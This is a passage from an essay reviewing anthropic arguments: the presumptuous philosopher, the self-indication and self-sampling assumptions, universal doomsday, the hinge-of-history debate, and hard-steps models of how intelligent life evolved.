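Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, also finds the philosopher completely unreasonable, but he thinks a follower of SIA needn't agree with her. In his view, a doomsday argument can use any description in place of a birth rank, provided that you know it fits you and that it fits the same number of people under both hypotheses. His example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute of April 2002. The more people there are, the less likely you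 are to be the one who fits that description. If T1 and T2 imply the same number of observers in some region that includes the philosopher, this shift toward fewer observers cancels SIA's shift toward more, and the theories are equally probable.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, sides with Bostrom and argues that Monton's attempt fails. Monton's assumption seems to fit two hypotheses about Earth's future, which share a past, better than it fits two cosmologies, since a universe with a trillion times as many observers has more chances to contain someone in the philosopher's position.

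### Olum against Bostrom and Ćirković

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are equally probable beforehand, but he doubts that they are. If a stranger asked you for a dollar today and promised ten tomorrow, you would probably refuse. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so you must trust such promises less as they grow. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. T2 would then start a trillion times less probable than T1, and SIA would make the two equally probable.

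Olum has another reason to want such a penalty. He imagines a crank who claims that every planet has copies of itself "on other planes", and that the number of copies is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The chance that every reputable scientist is mistaken about this is surely greater than one in that number, so without a penalty, SIA would make the crank's theory almost certain. Ćirković takes the example as evidence against SIA, because SIA seems to support any lunatic theory that posits enough people.

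Bostrom and Ćirković find the comparison with the stranger tenuous. Scientists who prefer simple theories want few independent assumptions, but they don't mind how many galaxies a theory implies, and cosmologists readily propose enormous or infinite universes. The physicists in the story also have, by stipulation, good theoretical grounds for treating T1 and T2 as equals.

They then change the story so that a penalty on size can't help. In 2200 physicists are choosing between T3 and T4, which agree about the size of the universe, but T4 implies a trillion times as many observers. The other civilizations are too far away for anyone to see the difference. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand that T4 is true, and she loses when an experiment favors T3. The experiment had one chance in a million of being misleading, so her odds against T3 fall only from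 a trillion to one to a million to one, and she gladly bets again.

Bostrom and Ćirković point out that Olum would undo SIA if he penalised theories for their number of observers instead of their size. The doomsday calculation would then contain a factor of 1/N for the penalty, N for existing and 1/N for the birth rank. The product is 1/N, so the 98% figure returns. This seems a decisive objection to any penalty exactly proportional to population, but Olum can still accept the philosopher's conclusion, and is willing to.

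Bostrom and Ćirković reject both the doomsday argument and SIA. They rely on Bostrom's theory of observer-moments, in which your reference class can change with what you know. Carlsmith objects that the theory breaks the ordinary rules for learning from evidence. In the case of the bearded observers, it lets the probability of heads stay at 1/2 after you look in the mirror and see a black beard. But that observation rules out one of the positions you might have occupied on heads and none on tails, so it should lower the probability of heads.

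Ćirković concludes that SIA is an *ad hoc* device whose only compelling merit is that it disposes of the doomsday argument. He discusses Leslie's example of a theory that planets form only at one special distance from the centre of the galaxy. If astronomers proposed this theory before they knew the Sun's position, and then found the Sun at that distance, the theory would seem strongly confirmed. Under SIA, however, the theory starts with a lower probability because it allows so few observers, and the discovery only makes it as probable as a rival theory that puts planets everywhere. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive but accepts it. Ćirković answers that assigning the lower starting probability simply assumes SIA, and that a theory deserves credit for risking refutation. The doomsday cancellation has the same structure, with an early place in history instead of a special place in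 the galaxy, so anyone who relies on SIA for humanity's future must also accept what it implies about planets.

Another of Ćirković's objections is weaker. He restates the philosopher's story in terms of density, so that T2 implies something like 10¹⁵ observers in every habitable planetary system, and says this is obviously false however much SIA favours it. But in Carlsmith's version of SIA, only observers who share your evidence count in a theory's favour, and people in such a crowded system would not see what we see.

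### Is anyone less presumptuous?

Defenders of SIA reply that its main rival, SSA, is just as presumptuous. Carlsmith imagines two cosmologies in which Earth sits at the centre of a finite sphere of space. One sphere is much larger and has many more observers, but the extra observers can all tell they are not at the centre. SIA favours neither theory, because both contain the same number of people in our position. Under SSA we should be extremely confident in the smaller sphere, whatever astronomers are about to find. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* offers an archaeological case. Researchers find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people much like us, and a follower of SSA tells them their data must be wrong, because it would be too surprising for us to come so late. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) objects that SIA favours universes of ridiculous size,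 but argues that supporters of the doomsday argument also become extremely certain about remote things they have never observed, only in the opposite direction.

*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) attributes the philosopher's presumption to her certainty that no other theory with a vast population could be true. If she gave even a small probability to, say, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, she would respond to a failed prediction by adopting that theory instead of concluding that T1 is true by a trillion-to-one fluke. She would be less stubborn about T2, but she would still move from one populous theory to the next, and it is hard to see what experiment could persuade her that the universe is small.

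A more helpful reply is that nobody should be certain of SIA. On Carlsmith's rough figures, someone who gives SIA a probability of 90% and SSA 10% might, once the physical evidence favours T1, give T1 a probability of about 10% instead of one in a trillion. If the philosopher loses a bet she placed because of SIA, that should also make her doubt SIA. Carlsmith adds that imagining her losing is a little unfair to SIA, since she would almost never lose if SIA is correct.

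SIA has its own version of Adam's deer, but the strange confidence is about the past. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a puppy, and you build a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed rooms if the boulder swerves. You then go into a sealed room yourself. Beforehand, SIA gives you no reason to expect the boulder to swerve. Once inside, unsure whether you are a copy, you should be confident that it did, although the puppy is almost certainly dead. Carlsmith concedes that this is not entirely innocuous. Still, a follower of SIA wouldn't build the machine to save the puppy, whereas a follower of SSA can expect to save it just by resolving to create a trillion people if it dies.

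The philosopher still looks foolish, and Carlsmith himself says only that we should consider accepting her conclusion. But SSA leads to conclusions about the cosmos that are no less presumptuous, and it also yields confident predictions about fair coins, so her example is a poor reason to prefer SSA.

### Infinite worlds

SIA has particular trouble with infinity. If one theory implies finitely many observers and another infinitely many, SIA gives the infinite theory infinite weight, so anyone who gives that theory any probability at all must become certain of it. As Ćirković notes, SIA would then rule out a finite universe before anyone had looked for evidence. If both theories imply infinitely many observers, their weights have no definite ratio and SIA gives no answer. This is a realistic possibility, because according to Bostrom and Ćirković most cosmologists probably think that the cosmos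 is infinite.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts the certainty and goes further, taking one's own existence as strong evidence that every possible person exists. It notes that some philosophers already hold views that imply this for other reasons, such as David Lewis's theory that every possible world is real. This is unlikely to reassure readers who think the presumptuous philosopher goes too far. Carlsmith thinks infinities also cause problems for SSA, though perhaps slightly less serious ones, and leave SIA's real-world implications notably unclear.

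Ćirković suggests comparing the density of observers instead of their total number, which at least allows comparisons between infinite universes. The density depends on how one averages over infinite space, and that choice could matter a great deal when comparing theories that differ on how common life is. It matters much less for the doomsday argument. If two hypotheses differ only in how long our civilization will last, the number of people who have lived so far, here and everywhere else, is the same under both. Any reasonable way of averaging then gives the same density of people in our position, so the 5% doesn't change.

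## Two later arguments for pessimism: rare long-lived civilizations and improbable importance

Olum pointed out that a follower of SSA can escape the doomsday argument if the universe holds many civilizations, because she was then probably born into a long-lived one. But most people in a long-lived civilization are born late, after their species has spread, and she wasn't. Her early birth may just be bad luck. Or long-lived civilizations may be so rare that they hold only a modest share of observers despite their large populations, in which case ours will probably not become one.

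### Universal doomsday

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin call this conclusion "universal doomsday". They start from inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely rapidly for a period. In most versions of the theory, space is infinite, so every history that physics allows happens somewhere. Some civilizations destroy themselves early and others fill their galaxies, but we don't know how common each outcome is.

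If this is right, our early position is evidence only about dangers that civilizations have in common. It gives us no reason to expect that an asteroid is already on course for Earth, since that would be local bad luck. But it raises the probability that solar systems usually form with far more asteroids than astronomers think, because civilizations everywhere would then tend to die sooner. Similarly, Knobe and colleagues advise worrying less about whether a particular nearby star will explode than about whether supernovae are deadlier to nearby life than we believe.

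*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* points out a slip in their calculation. They apply Bayes's theorem to the chance that a civilization is short-lived, but "a civilization" means a randomly chosen one in one part of the formula and our own in another. The remedy is to treat each possible frequency of long-lived civilizations as a separate hypothesis, as Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) do in *Universal Doomsday*.

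They assume that civilizations come in two sizes. A short-lived one has, say, 200 billion people, and a long-lived one has R times as many. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and call people early if they are among the first 200 billion in their civilization. Every civilization has the same number of early people, but the average civilization has 1 − f + fR times that number altogether. So for a random observer:

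P(early | f) = 1 / (1 − f + fR)

If R is 1,000 and one civilization in ten is long-lived, only about 1% of observers are early. If one civilization in a thousand is long-lived, about half of observers are early. Being early is therefore evidence that f is small.

Once f is known, the chance that our own civilization is long-lived is simply f, because both kinds contain equally many early people. Gerig and colleagues first suppose that every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which makes our initial chance 50%. They then weight each value by the likelihood above and take the average:

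P(ours is long-lived | we are early) = ∫ f/(1 − f + fR) df ÷ ∫ 1/(1 − f + fR) df = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares the result with that of the original doomsday argument, also starting from 50%.

| R, the size of a long-lived civilization relative to a short-lived one | Universal doomsday | Original doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
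| 1,000 | 14% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 million | 7% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 5% | about 1 in a billion |

The results differ so much because the original argument in effect allows only two values of f: 1, where every civilization is long-lived, and 0, where none is. Our being early is strong evidence against the first. The uniform prior also allows for values such as 10% or 0.1%. After the update, each factor of ten between 1/R and 1 has roughly the same probability. When R is a billion, there are nine such bands, each with a probability of about 11%. The top band, in which more than a tenth of civilizations are long-lived, accounts for nearly all of the 5%.

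### How many threats?

A uniform prior for f suits a civilization that faces a single threat. If there are several independent threats, and the fraction of civilizations that survive each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then f is the product of these fractions. Such products are often tiny, as in the toy model of value as a product of five factors. Gerig and colleagues find that with N threats, and ln R much larger than N, our chance of a long future is about N!/(ln R)ᴺ, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.

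When R is a billion, the chance falls from 25% to about 0.5% with two threats, and from 3% to about 0.003% with five. These chances are still far higher than the original argument allows, but they are no longer "a few percent".

Nobody knows how many threats there are. Before the 1930s, people could not have put nuclear war on the list. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin therefore also try models in which half of all civilizations survive each threat and the number of threats is uncertain. In one model, the probability of facing N threats falls off steeply, along a bell curve, and our chance of a long future ends up at 2 or 3%. In another it falls by a quarter with each extra threat, and for R equal to a billion our chance ends up at about four in a million. Yet the two models give nearly the same chance before the update, about 40%. (The paper prints about 80% for both, but its own formulas give half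 that.)

The models diverge because their prior probabilities for long lists of threats differ. Each additional threat halves the fraction of civilizations that survive, which makes being early up to twice as likely. In the second model, each additional threat lowers the prior probability by only a quarter, so the update favours ever longer lists. Under the bell curve, the prior eventually falls faster than the likelihood rises.

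Even a slight suspicion that f is very small can dominate the answer. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that only a billionth of civilizations grow large, and R is much greater than a billion, their probability of a long future cannot exceed about one in a thousand. Few people have considered opinions about possibilities that remote. The figures of 5% and four in a million both come from priors a sensible person might hold, so the universal doomsday argument doesn't support any particular number.

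SIA would cancel this argument as it cancels the original, but Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree about whether to accept SIA. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* defends a version that is supposed to survive even if existing people are like random draws from a pool of possible people. If there are so many civilizations that every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere, larger civilizations can't make your existence more likely, so nothing offsets your low birth rank. This requires the number of possible people to be finite and smaller than the number who actually exist. It also requires considering only whether you exist, not how many copies of you there are. Carlsmith's form of SIA counts every copy that shares your evidence. A universe of long-lived civilizations contains as many of those copies as a universe of short-lived ones, so his form still cancels the argument.

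### Why are we not in a large civilization?

Anyone who accepts that long-lived civilizations are rare still has to explain what stops the others. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum argues that there is no plausible explanation, and that something must be wrong with either our reasoning or our picture of the universe.

Olum considers only the observers who exist now. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If 1% of them have a planet that could hold ten billion people, a civilization that settled them all would have a billion times Earth's population. Sun-like stars formed billions of years before the Sun did, and most estimates of the time needed to colonize a galaxy are well under a billion years, so in an infinite universe some civilizations have already done it. If only one in ten existing civilizations has, then only about one observer in a hundred million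 is, like us, outside a galaxy-wide civilization. A few civilizations might also have spread over ten million galaxies, or captured enough of each star's energy to support a billion times as many people there, which would make our position even more unusual. Olum thinks that at most one observer in a billion is in a civilization like ours. Scientists would normally reject a theory that made an observation this improbable.

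Our position is ordinary only if fewer than about one civilization in a billion becomes large. Nuclear war, natural disasters and technological accidents could each destroy many civilizations, and others might choose not to expand. But Olum finds it hard to believe that these together stop all but one in a billion.

The difficulty remains under the uniform prior used by Gerig and colleagues. Averaged over that prior, the probability of being early is ln R/(R − 1), which is about one in 50 million when R is a billion. So even someone open-minded about how many civilizations survive should have been astonished to find themselves early. Either people should have expected tiny values of f from the beginning, or it is a mistake to compare oneself to a random draw from all observers.

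Olum considers several ways of changing that comparison. One is to treat ourselves as a typical civilization instead of typical individuals, so that large civilizations get no extra weight. He replies with an experiment that divides thousands of people into equal numbers of 10-person and 1,000-person groups. A participant would expect to be in a large group and would be surprised to find only nine companions, and discussing this with them should not make it less surprising.

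Another response is that only members of small civilizations wonder about this, because large ones settled the matter long ago. Olum answers that the same reasoning would undermine ordinary physics. When he wrote, physicists had not yet detected the Higgs particle and had concluded that it could not be very light, since they would probably have detected a light one already. If civilizations that have found the particle don't count because they have stopped looking, the failure to detect it is no longer evidence about its mass.

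He is also unpersuaded that the universe is too small to contain large civilizations, that colonizing a galaxy is impossible, or that we are a forgotten colony of a large civilization. He thinks the most reasonable explanation combines several factors. Perhaps 10% of civilizations survive nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those still consist of separate individuals, and 10% of those decide to colonize their galaxies. Nine such factors would leave one civilization in a billion, though he calls this a stretch.

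Two of his four examples, a civilization that stays at home and one whose members merge into a few vast minds, are not catastrophes. Either civilization might have a long and very good future with few observers in it. The universal doomsday argument, like the original argument, is no evidence against such a future.

### Improbable importance

The arguments so far use our position in the order of births. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, instead uses our importance, which he thinks is evidence of a kind that SIA cannot cancel. He begins with a view held by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called the present era the "time of perils". Leslie and the philosopher Derek Parfit held similar views. On this view, humans have recently become able to destroy themselves, and may soon be able to secure their future by settling other planets. If they get through the next few centuries, the risk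 of extinction will become very low and stay so for a very long time.

If so, people alive now are unusually important. Mogensen measures a person's importance by how much their actions might raise or lower the total value of human history, compared with making no difference. For each action open to the person, he multiplies the size of each possible change, whether good or bad, by its probability on that person's evidence, then adds the results. The person's importance is the highest total among their actions. People who could have reduced the risk of extinction are therefore important even if they never tried to, or tried and failed.

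Earlier generations also affected the future, but could not do so reliably or predictably. Later generations will have less at stake, since the great danger will have passed. So in Mogensen's simplified example, only the ten billion people who live during the time of perils are as important as we are, whatever happens afterwards. That puts us in the most important 10% of people if humanity dies out soon and 100 billion people ever live, but in the most important 0.01% if it survives and 100 trillion do.

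Under SSA, being this important is a thousand times more probable if humanity dies out soon. Someone who initially gave early extinction a 5% chance should therefore raise that to about 98%, exactly as in the doomsday argument.

Mogensen's new contribution is to explain why this shift survives when the doomsday shift does not. He grants that SIA favours the larger population by a factor of a thousand. He then considers the knowledge you express by saying "I am here now", where "here now" is a place and time that exactly one person occupies, however long humanity lasts. You are a thousand times more likely to be that person if the total population is smaller, which cancels the factor from SIA. Your birth rank adds no more evidence. It could show only that you were born before anyone who would exist only if humanity survives, and you already know this if someone occupies your place and time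 even when humanity dies out soon. Similarly, once a witness has said that a mugger wore a blue jumper, you gain no more evidence from the witness saying that the mugger either wore a blue jumper or was a green elephant.

But you can know that you are here now without knowing how important you are. According to Mogensen, learning how important you are gives you further evidence for a short future. SIA can't cancel this evidence, because you would be counting the same factor twice. He accepts that if you had learned of your importance first, SIA would have cancelled that evidence instead, and your location would still have been evidence for a short future.

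This step is doubtful. If you know enough about "here now" to locate it in history, you know that whoever occupies it lives in the time of perils, and so is important on either hypothesis. Your importance is then no more surprising if humanity survives. If you have no idea where in history "here now" is, the sentence "I am here now" would have been true wherever you were, so it is hard to see how it cancels the factor from SIA. Mogensen's argument requires the sentence to be informative enough to cancel that factor but not enough to reveal your importance. On Carlsmith's simpler way of counting, only one person has all your evidence, including your importance, whether or not humanity survives, so the 5% stays the same. The argument does work for people who accept only SSA, but it gives them no more reason for pessimism than the doomsday argument already did.

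### Giving up our power instead

Even if the inference is valid, a person can avoid the conclusion by rejecting a premise. Mogensen considers whether our era might be less unusual than it seems. If the risk of extinction never fell from 15% a century, which he takes as a plausible figure for this one, humanity would have a better than even chance of being extinct within 450 years and would almost certainly be extinct within 3,000, so this possibility is hardly less pessimistic. Alternatively, the risk might fall and then rise again when the stars burn out in about 100 trillion years. Our level of risk might then be about average, but our era would still be unusually important, because far less of the future would remain to be saved by the time the stars burned out.

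He leans toward resolving the problem by supposing that we are nearly powerless. Perhaps slow institutions and complicated networks keep anything a person does about these risks from having much effect, and we are like triceratops watching the asteroid fall. We would then be no more important than many of the people who come after us, so our position would not be surprising even if humanity survived the time of perils.

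The powerlessness would have to be extreme, because anyone who could cut the risk of extinction by even a millionth of one percentage point would be far more important than nearly everybody born after the danger had passed. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that such a cut is worth at least 100 million lives. It is also odd to lower one's estimate of what campaigns or research can achieve merely because a high estimate would make one special. Mogensen says he doesn't know whether to accept the pessimistic conclusion or the conclusion that we have so little power. He is also unsure whether reducing the risk of extinction would still be a high priority if the second conclusion were true.

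### The most influential time

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) uses the same surprise to argue mainly against the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number. He measures a person's influence by how much expected good they could do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. Parfit's phrase "the hinge of history" expresses a similar idea. Some people believe the claim because they think we are living in the time of perils, and others because they expect an artificial intelligence far beyond human level to permanently set the values that govern everything afterwards.

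If a trillion trillion people are still to come, self-sampling makes the prior probability of being among the million most influential one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. To raise the second figure to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim that we are that influential by about ten million to one. According to MacAskill, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one, whereas the case for our special influence rests on informal arguments about the future.

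One objection is that improbable things happen, as when a shuffled pack of cards ends up in some improbable order. MacAskill replies that our apparent influence is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which should make you suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if your reasoning implies that you are one of the most influential people who will ever live, you have probably made a mistake. Part of the reason may be that the present is more vivid than the future, and that people who want action on extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is unusually great.

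There is strong evidence on the other side, and MacAskill accepts some of it. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everyone and a given amount of resources is a relatively large share of the total. Economic growth is also unusually fast and cannot stay that way. At 2% a year, the world economy in 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If critical inventions decide the future, they are more likely to come in a period like this. But these considerations apply to the next few centuries as much as to our lifetimes, so a donor who could invest for a more influential generation would still have reason to wait.

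The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different prior, or starting probability, for the claim that we are among the most influential people. MacAskill objects that this prior would be highly sensitive to the choice of reference class and would have implied that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. He thinks any advantage of living early should count as evidence rather than be part of the prior.

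He also argues from the historical trend. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most risks to humanity and held moral beliefs that we now deplore. Since knowledge will keep growing, later people should be able to do more good than we can. Replying in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) notes that the same trend makes us the most influential people so far, which self-sampling also makes improbable. And if investment has become more valuable at the same rate as direct spending, the trend gives no reason to wait.

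Mogensen's other criticism matters more for the long-run future. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that a vast number of people will live, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive, so someone who agrees with him expects a huge population only on average. Let N be the number of people who now exist or will exist, in millions. The prior probability of being in the top million is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

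This supports the claim that our time is decisive, but not the hope that humanity will survive it. Nearly all of that one in 77,000 chance comes from the case in which the present generation is the last. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance that we are in the top million is as small as MacAskill said. So someone who accepts SSA and becomes convinced that we are in the top million would have to be almost certain that humanity is about to end. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by doubting that we are so influential. If he is right, the future depends less on us, but a great future is no less likely.

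## What the improbable steps already passed can show

As Sandberg points out, every intelligent species in the universe would have a series of lucky coincidences behind it, however unlikely the series was. So the fact that our ancestors came through a long series of steps that look improbable doesn't show that our lineage is good at getting through them. The dates of the steps may be more informative than the fact that they happened.

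### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Evolution took nearly 5 billion years to produce them, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total. The first figure depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for them to be so close.

Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers. If evolution usually needs far less time, we should expect to be on a much younger planet. If it needs about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it needs far more, most planets become uninhabitable before any observers appear, and the few that produce observers probably do so fairly late. Carter preferred this last possibility and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

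Carter attributed the rarity of intelligent life to a small number of hard steps, each improbable in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

### Why hard steps take equal times

Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, and intelligent life requires two steps in a fixed order. The first takes 10T on average and the second 1,000T. Only about one planet in 20,000 completes both in time.

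You might expect that on those planets the second step took a hundred times as long as the first. In fact, they took about the same time on average. Let a and b be the rates of the two steps, so that a = 1/(10T) and b = 1/(1,000T). The probability density for the first step happening at time s and the second at a later time t is:

a e^(−as) × b e^(−b(t−s)) ≈ ab

Each exponential is the chance that a step has not happened yet. Because both steps are so slow, these factors stay above 0.9 throughout the window. The remaining factor, ab, does not depend on s or t. So every pair of dates in the right order is about equally probable, as if two moments had been picked at random and the earlier one assigned to the first step. Two random moments divide the window into three parts with an average length of T/3, so on average the first step takes T/3, the second takes another T/3, and T/3 remains at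 the end.

The difficulty of the hard steps affects only how many planets complete them. If the second step were a million times harder, one-millionth as many planets would complete both, but the timing of the steps on those planets would follow the same pattern. On planets that complete n hard steps within the available time T, each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the average time left over is the same. Easy steps take their usual time.

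The chance of completing all n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers have used the same model to describe the onset of cancer since 1953, have confirmed this pattern, and sometimes use it to infer how many rare mutations a cancer needs. *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the equal-time result to branching paths with steps of any difficulty, though he warned against relying too much on simple models.

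### Counting the steps on Earth

The leftover time depends on n, the number of hard steps, so we can estimate n from it. Carter originally thought Earth had about as much time ahead as behind, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot for complex life in only about a billion years. If five sixths of the window has passed, the formula gives five steps. Carter's revised range is four to eight, and Watson's (2008) best guess is four.

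A single leftover interval cannot determine the number of steps precisely. Under the model, the probability density for finishing n steps five sixths of the way through the window is proportional to n(5/6)ⁿ⁻¹. This density is only about one and a half times as high for five or six steps as for two or twelve.

The dates of earlier transitions provide another test. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argues that the durations of the hard steps and the time remaining after them should all follow similar distributions. Carter proposes six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and civilization. The gaps between the later ones average about 0.8 billion years, close to the time Earth will remain habitable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent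 life*, examine five popular candidates and find that the longest gap between them is only two or three times the shortest.

The model predicts that the gaps between steps will be equal only on average, though its proponents often treat this even spacing as support for it. If five steps fall at random in a window, there is only about a one in ten chance that the longest of the four gaps between them is at most three times the shortest. Earth's record is, if anything, too regular for the model. One likely reason is that people choose the candidate steps after seeing their dates. Carter, for example, considered counting each of the four geological eons as one step, found their lengths too unequal, and assigned two steps to each of the longer ones.

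### Estimating the difficulty

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, choose a list of transitions and use the dates to estimate how hard each one was, rather than assuming that they were hard. In one version, oceans make Earth habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life begins 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei appear 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence appears now, with a billion habitable years left.

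They start with no opinion about even the rough size of each expected waiting time, so they treat every factor of ten as equally likely, from the few minutes a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. For each combination of waiting times, they calculate the probability of the observed dates and divide it by the probability that all the transitions happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable. They divide because nobody would be here to collect the dates if the transitions hadn't all happened in time.

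The dates are then strong evidence against short waiting times, because a transition that usually takes 100 million years would hardly ever take two billion. They are not similarly strong evidence against extremely long waiting times, because once a step is hard, making it even harder does not change when successful planets complete it. The table gives the results for the three transitions.

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all three transitions in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using them |
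|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take 10²⁴ as the rough number of stars in the observable universe, so the last row implies a 70% probability that success is rare enough for us to be probably alone in it. That figure depends heavily on the longest expected time they allow for a transition. With a limit of about 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that more than one Earth-like planet in ten succeeds. With a limit of about 6 billion years, that probability would be 50%.

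They consider such limits unreasonable because a transition might need many specific changes to happen together, and each extra yes-or-no requirement halves its rate. This is a good reason to allow for extremely long waiting times, but it does not show that any transition had one. If rates are constant, the dates are good evidence that intelligence does not evolve quickly and reliably, but much weaker evidence that we are alone.

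If any of these transitions happened more than once independently, it is not extraordinarily hard. Multicellular life, for example, arose more than 40 times, so multicellularity in general cannot be a very hard step. The model also predicts that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, are much less habitable than Earth. Otherwise life there would have far longer to evolve, nearly all observers would live around red dwarfs, and we should expect to live around one too.

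The result also depends on rejecting SIA. A follower of SIA multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that a planet produces observers, which cancels the division that corrects for selection and makes the extremely long waiting times very improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this but set SIA aside because it also favours enormous universes and theories like the one held by Olum's crank.

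### Life's early start

Life seems to have begun within about half a billion years of Earth's formation. In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued that this quick start makes life likely to be common elsewhere. "A Lonely Universe", an essay by one of them in *Inference*, compares this kind of reasoning to giving crows a range of puzzles without knowing how hard each one is.

If you see only the crows that finish a long series of puzzles before dark, they must all have solved the first one fairly early, even if most crows never solve it. Their speed is therefore weaker evidence that the first puzzle is easy than it would be if you had watched every crow. Likewise, if five hard steps all happen at random times within a window of 5.5 billion years, there is a 38% chance that the first comes within half a billion years. Life's early start on Earth is therefore unsurprising even if life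 hardly ever begins, as Hanson argued in 1998.

Brewer and colleagues put a number on the evidence. They suppose that there are N habitable planets with a window T, that life begins on each at an unknown rate λ, and that ours got life at time tₐ. The support for each value of λ is then proportional to:

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λtₐ) / (1 − e^(−λT))

The first factor is the probability that life begins somewhere. The rest is the probability density for the date on our planet, given that life begins there before the window closes. With half a billion years for tₐ and 10 billion for T, this density is highest, at about 0.74, when λ is two origins per billion years. It approaches 0.1 as λ gets smaller. So the early date favours a rate of two per billion years over an extremely low one by only about seven to one. The first factor counts strongly against low rates only when they are so low that life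 would probably have begun nowhere.

Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out life being very rare. The stronger conclusion of 2002 came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates, as Brewer pointed out in 2008 and David Spiegel and Edwin Turner did in 2012. Someone who thinks λ could lie anywhere within a range of dozens of orders of magnitude will not learn much from odds of seven to one.

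Their calculation assumes that planets where life began late have as many observers as planets where it began early, which they concede may be unrealistic. If the later steps are hard, most planets where life begins late will run out of time before observers evolve, which makes an early start even less informative. Only a much faster start would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough.

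### Perhaps the steps were not hard

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They aim to offer a testable alternative in which Earth's environment determined when the steps occurred, but they do not claim to have refuted Carter.

A transition that seems to have happened only once may be easier than people often assume, because other lineages may have made it and died out without leaving recognizable traces. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed that this was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if those three had lived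 and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

The first organisms to make a transition can also prevent others from repeating it. They may occupy all the available niches, or change the conditions that made the transition possible. Photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air, ending the oxygen-free conditions in which life first arose.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans took so long to appear because Earth was not habitable for them until recently. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, which Earth reached reliably only 400 million years ago, after 91% of its history. Carter's assumption that Earth was equally suitable throughout is therefore false for humans. Cells with nuclei needed much less oxygen, but even they probably could not have appeared until about 2.2 billion years ago.

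Carter had already attributed the rise of oxygen largely to life itself, possibly as a consequence of one of the hard steps. If geology or astronomy caused the delay instead, the useful window began less than a billion years ago and has about a billion years left, and he returns to his original estimate of one or two hard steps. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. But they accept that if the rise was unlikely to happen soon enough, there would still be hard steps, but in geology instead of biology.

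Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made faster rates more probable, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance of arising. Accounting for oxygen therefore doesn't remove the prior's uncertainty about very slow transitions.

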